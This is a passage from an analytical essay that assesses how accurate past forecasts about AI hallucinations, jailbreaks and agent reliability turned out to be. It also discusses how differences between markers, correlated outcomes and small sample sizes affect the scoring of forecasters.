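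Bowman and Sutskever both reasoned from how models work, but Bowman's prediction succeeded and Sutskever's failed. Both thought a model already contained much of what it needed to be truthful, but Bowman claimed much less. John Schulman, Sutskever's colleague at OpenAI, had a more precise idea, according to The Decoder. He argued that models seemed able to estimate whether they knew the answer to a simple question, so developers could train them on examples of expressing doubt, challenging a false premise or admitting a mistake. Reinforcement learning would then teach them when to do so. Schulman also predicted that a smaller model trained on ChatGPT's answers would learn to hallucinate more, because it would copy the answers without having the same knowledge. The later gains from declining to answer fit his account much better than Sutskever's.

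Past experience with similar flaws was a good guide to whether a weakness would last. Marcus relied on it, and his predictions about GPT-4's hallucinations and jailbreaks were more accurate than his prediction about connecting GPT-4 to other software. A flaw can last for years and still become rare enough, or easy enough to work around, that people put up with it.

Orlick and Gates both based their forecasts on how hard companies would work on the problem. Orlick was counting on firms like Google, which he thought "have to fix this problem" because people expect a search engine to be accurate, O'Brien reported. Google's models became the most cautious of the leading ones on AA-Omniscience in 2026, although Gemini had the worst results in the broadcasters' audit a year earlier. Gates argued that innovation would come much faster than after the invention of the microprocessor because so much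 of the industry was turning to AI, according to Fortune (2023). He was right about the effort but wrong about how soon it would stop models from inventing facts. Companies' incentive to solve a problem doesn't determine how hard it is to solve. Orlick avoided Gates's mistake because he didn't give a date or promise perfection.

Wolf and colleagues' theorem is the best example of a successful argument from a theoretical limit, since jailbreaks still exist. The clearest failure is LeCun's argument that errors compound. He knew the field as well as anyone, but he applied one idea to every kind of output and kept it after the results of reasoning models had contradicted it. In April 2026 he told an audience at Brown University that "AI sucks" and that systems that manipulate language fool people into thinking they are smart.

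Expertise alone didn't make forecasters accurate, since Sutskever and Altman were experts and still got their predictions wrong. Reviewing one's own mistakes probably helps, and Jacob Steinhardt and Jessica Taylor both did so in public. But the people who review their forecasts also write them down carefully, so we can't tell from the record how much each habit helps.

### Too little capability, too much reliability?

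One common explanation of these errors is that forecasters underestimated models' capabilities and overestimated their reliability. Gates's essay supports this most neatly. He predicted that maths errors and invented facts would be fixed by the same date, but only the maths forecast came true, and only on a lenient reading. The tournaments and surveys also mostly underestimated capabilities, and forecasters clearly overestimated reliability on the fivefold question.

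A scenario that the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 supports only half of the explanation. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) checked the scenario's 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 completely correct, 9 partly correct and 7 wrong. The reviewer thought that Kokotajlo had expected too little of AI's capabilities and that his technical predictions were better than his social ones. But Kokotajlo didn't overestimate reliability. He expected impressive results by 2024 from groups of AI systems working together, but wrote that for most tasks it was "not yet possible to get it to do OK all the time", which is a fair description of the agents of 2024.

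The table has counterexamples to both halves. Palihapitiya, the 2022 timeline and the State of AI Report all overestimated how capable agents would be. On reliability, the median forecast for dschwarz and will_aldred's question about GPT-4's factual accuracy was six months too late, and LeCun was far too pessimistic about long answers.

A better description is that people underestimated progress on tests and overestimated it in finished products. This fits both the benchmark forecasts and Palihapitiya's forecast about software companies, and Prieto suggested something similar after the earlier Metaculus tournament. It doesn't explain why the surveyed researchers thought agents wouldn't be able to build a website that accepts payments until 2028. But that forecast covered five years, while most of the overoptimistic ones covered two years or less.

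### Markers disagree

Any comparison of forecasters or their reasoning depends on who marks the predictions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil published a long list of predictions for 2009, and Armstrong's volunteers marked 172 of them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group of volunteers marked the same predictions separately.

| Marker | True or weakly true |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil, on one count | 102 of 108 (94%) |
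| Kurzweil, on another count | 127 of 147 (86%) |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% |
| Second group of volunteers | 30% |

Kurzweil had an obvious interest in a high score, but even the two groups of volunteers were 12 points apart. Platform users' lead over researchers on the strict reading is only slightly larger, at 15 points.

Readers of Armstrong's results suggested several innocent reasons for such gaps. Some predictions were vague, and markers may not know how widespread a technology has become. It also isn't obvious how to count a prediction with two parts. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true, so the sentence earned half marks for predicting that ordinary roads would still exist.

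Some reviewers therefore account for difficulty. The review of Kokotajlo's scenario multiplied a correctness score from 0 to 2 by a difficulty score from 1 to 5. A near miss on a speculative forecast earns 1 × 3 = 3 points, while an obvious forecast that comes true earns 2 × 1 = 2. This method would help the executives and hurt those who predicted that GPT-4 would make mistakes. But a forecaster loses no points for being completely wrong, however difficult the forecast. Holden Karnofsky, who reviewed science-fiction writers' predictions on his blog, Cold Takes, admitted that there was "no clear quantitative benchmark" for a good record.

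The choice of test matters as much as the choice of marker. On OpenAI's everyday prompts, GPT-5 improved 4.3-fold on GPT-4o. But the company Vectara, which checks how often summaries contain made-up material, found it in 1.4% of GPT-5's summaries and 1.8% of GPT-4's, according to TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did*. That 1.3-fold reduction would make Altman's "much, much better place" hard to defend. GPT-4's rate on the same test was already far below the 20% that Suleyman counted as "largely eliminated".

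The date of grading also affects which forecasters appear to have done best. In spring 2025, news such as Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more* made Altman's forecast look very unlikely to come true, but by September GPT-5 had made it look reasonable.

People who score predictions also make simple mistakes. The review of Kokotajlo's scenario reported totals of 8 partly correct predictions and 6 wrong ones, but its yearly figures add up to 9 and 7. A commenter noticed the discrepancy but wrongly concluded that there were 37 predictions instead of 35. The reviewer also had an AI model, o3-mini, score the predictions for 2022 and 2023 without web search, and its scores differed from the human ones by an average of 0.75 on the two-point scale.

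Armstrong and Sotala concluded in a 2012 paper that AI experts' predictions of when human-level AI would arrive were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, and both men agreed with her. The correction removes a popular reason for thinking that experts predict no better than non-experts, though it doesn't show that they predict better.

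### Memorable forecasts, shared outcomes and money

People remember striking predictions. O'Brien's 2023 headline quotes Bender's "This isn't fixable", while Orlick's more accurate forecast appears near the end of the article. Many executives presumably expected slow progress and were not quoted in the news, so the table probably makes executives look more reckless than they were.

Choosing forecasters after the results are known can also make lucky guessers look skilled. If 64 people each answer six yes/no questions by tossing a coin, on average one of them will get all six right. Anyone who looks back for the person who "saw it coming" will find that one and may never hear of the other 63.

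Many of the forecasts also depend on the same events. Seven of those in the table, from Sutskever, Gates, Altman (two), Suleyman, Metaculus and Manifold, turn largely on how truthful the leading models were in 2025. Had OpenAI released GPT-5 six months earlier, Gates would have been right on the lenient reading, and the executives' score would have risen from four out of seven to five, although none of them would have forecast any better. For n forecasts with an average correlation of r between their results, the equivalent number of independent forecasts is

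n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With seven forecasts and an assumed correlation of 0.5, this gives 1.75, so the seven together are worth fewer than two independent ones.

Many of the forecasters had a commercial or professional interest in the subject. Altman and Suleyman ran AI companies, and Crovitz's company sold a remedy for false news. Among the critics, LeCun promotes a rival design for AI, and Marcus has built much of his public reputation on the failures of language models. A commercial interest is a reason to check a forecast, but it doesn't make the forecast wrong. Orlick and Amodei were both selling AI, and their forecasts were right on both readings. Altman was candid about his own product at the event where he made his optimistic forecast, telling the audience that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth".

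### How many forecasts would be enough?

Suppose a forecaster claims to be right 70% of the time but is really right 60% of the time. A fair test should have no more than a 5% chance of rejecting the claim if it is true (the significance level) and an 80% chance of rejecting it if the real rate is 60% (the power). The number of independent questions it needs is

n = (1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 172

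where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for that significance level and power.

Marking errors raise the number of questions the test needs. Bosse and colleagues estimated that their automatic system gave the wrong verdict on about 5% of questions. At that error rate, a forecaster who is right 70% of the time appears to be right 68% of the time, and one who is right 60% of the time appears to be right 59%. This shrinks the gap between them from ten points to nine, so the test needs about 220 questions. In their study, a person took 13 minutes to mark each question carefully, even with help from AI, so marking 220 questions would take about 48 hours.

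On the strict reading, the table has 20 decided forecasts across all groups. Even if they were independent, 20 forecasts would be too few to distinguish a claimed rate of 70% from a true rate above about 40%. The gap between researchers (three of five) and executives (two of eight) is even weaker evidence. If both groups were equally good, a gap at least this large in the researchers' favor would occur by chance about one time in four.

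The gap between forecasts of persistence and forecasts of improvement is harder to dismiss as chance. If the forecasts were independent, a gap at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in 25. But they are not all independent, because seven of them depend largely on how truthful a few models were in 2025.
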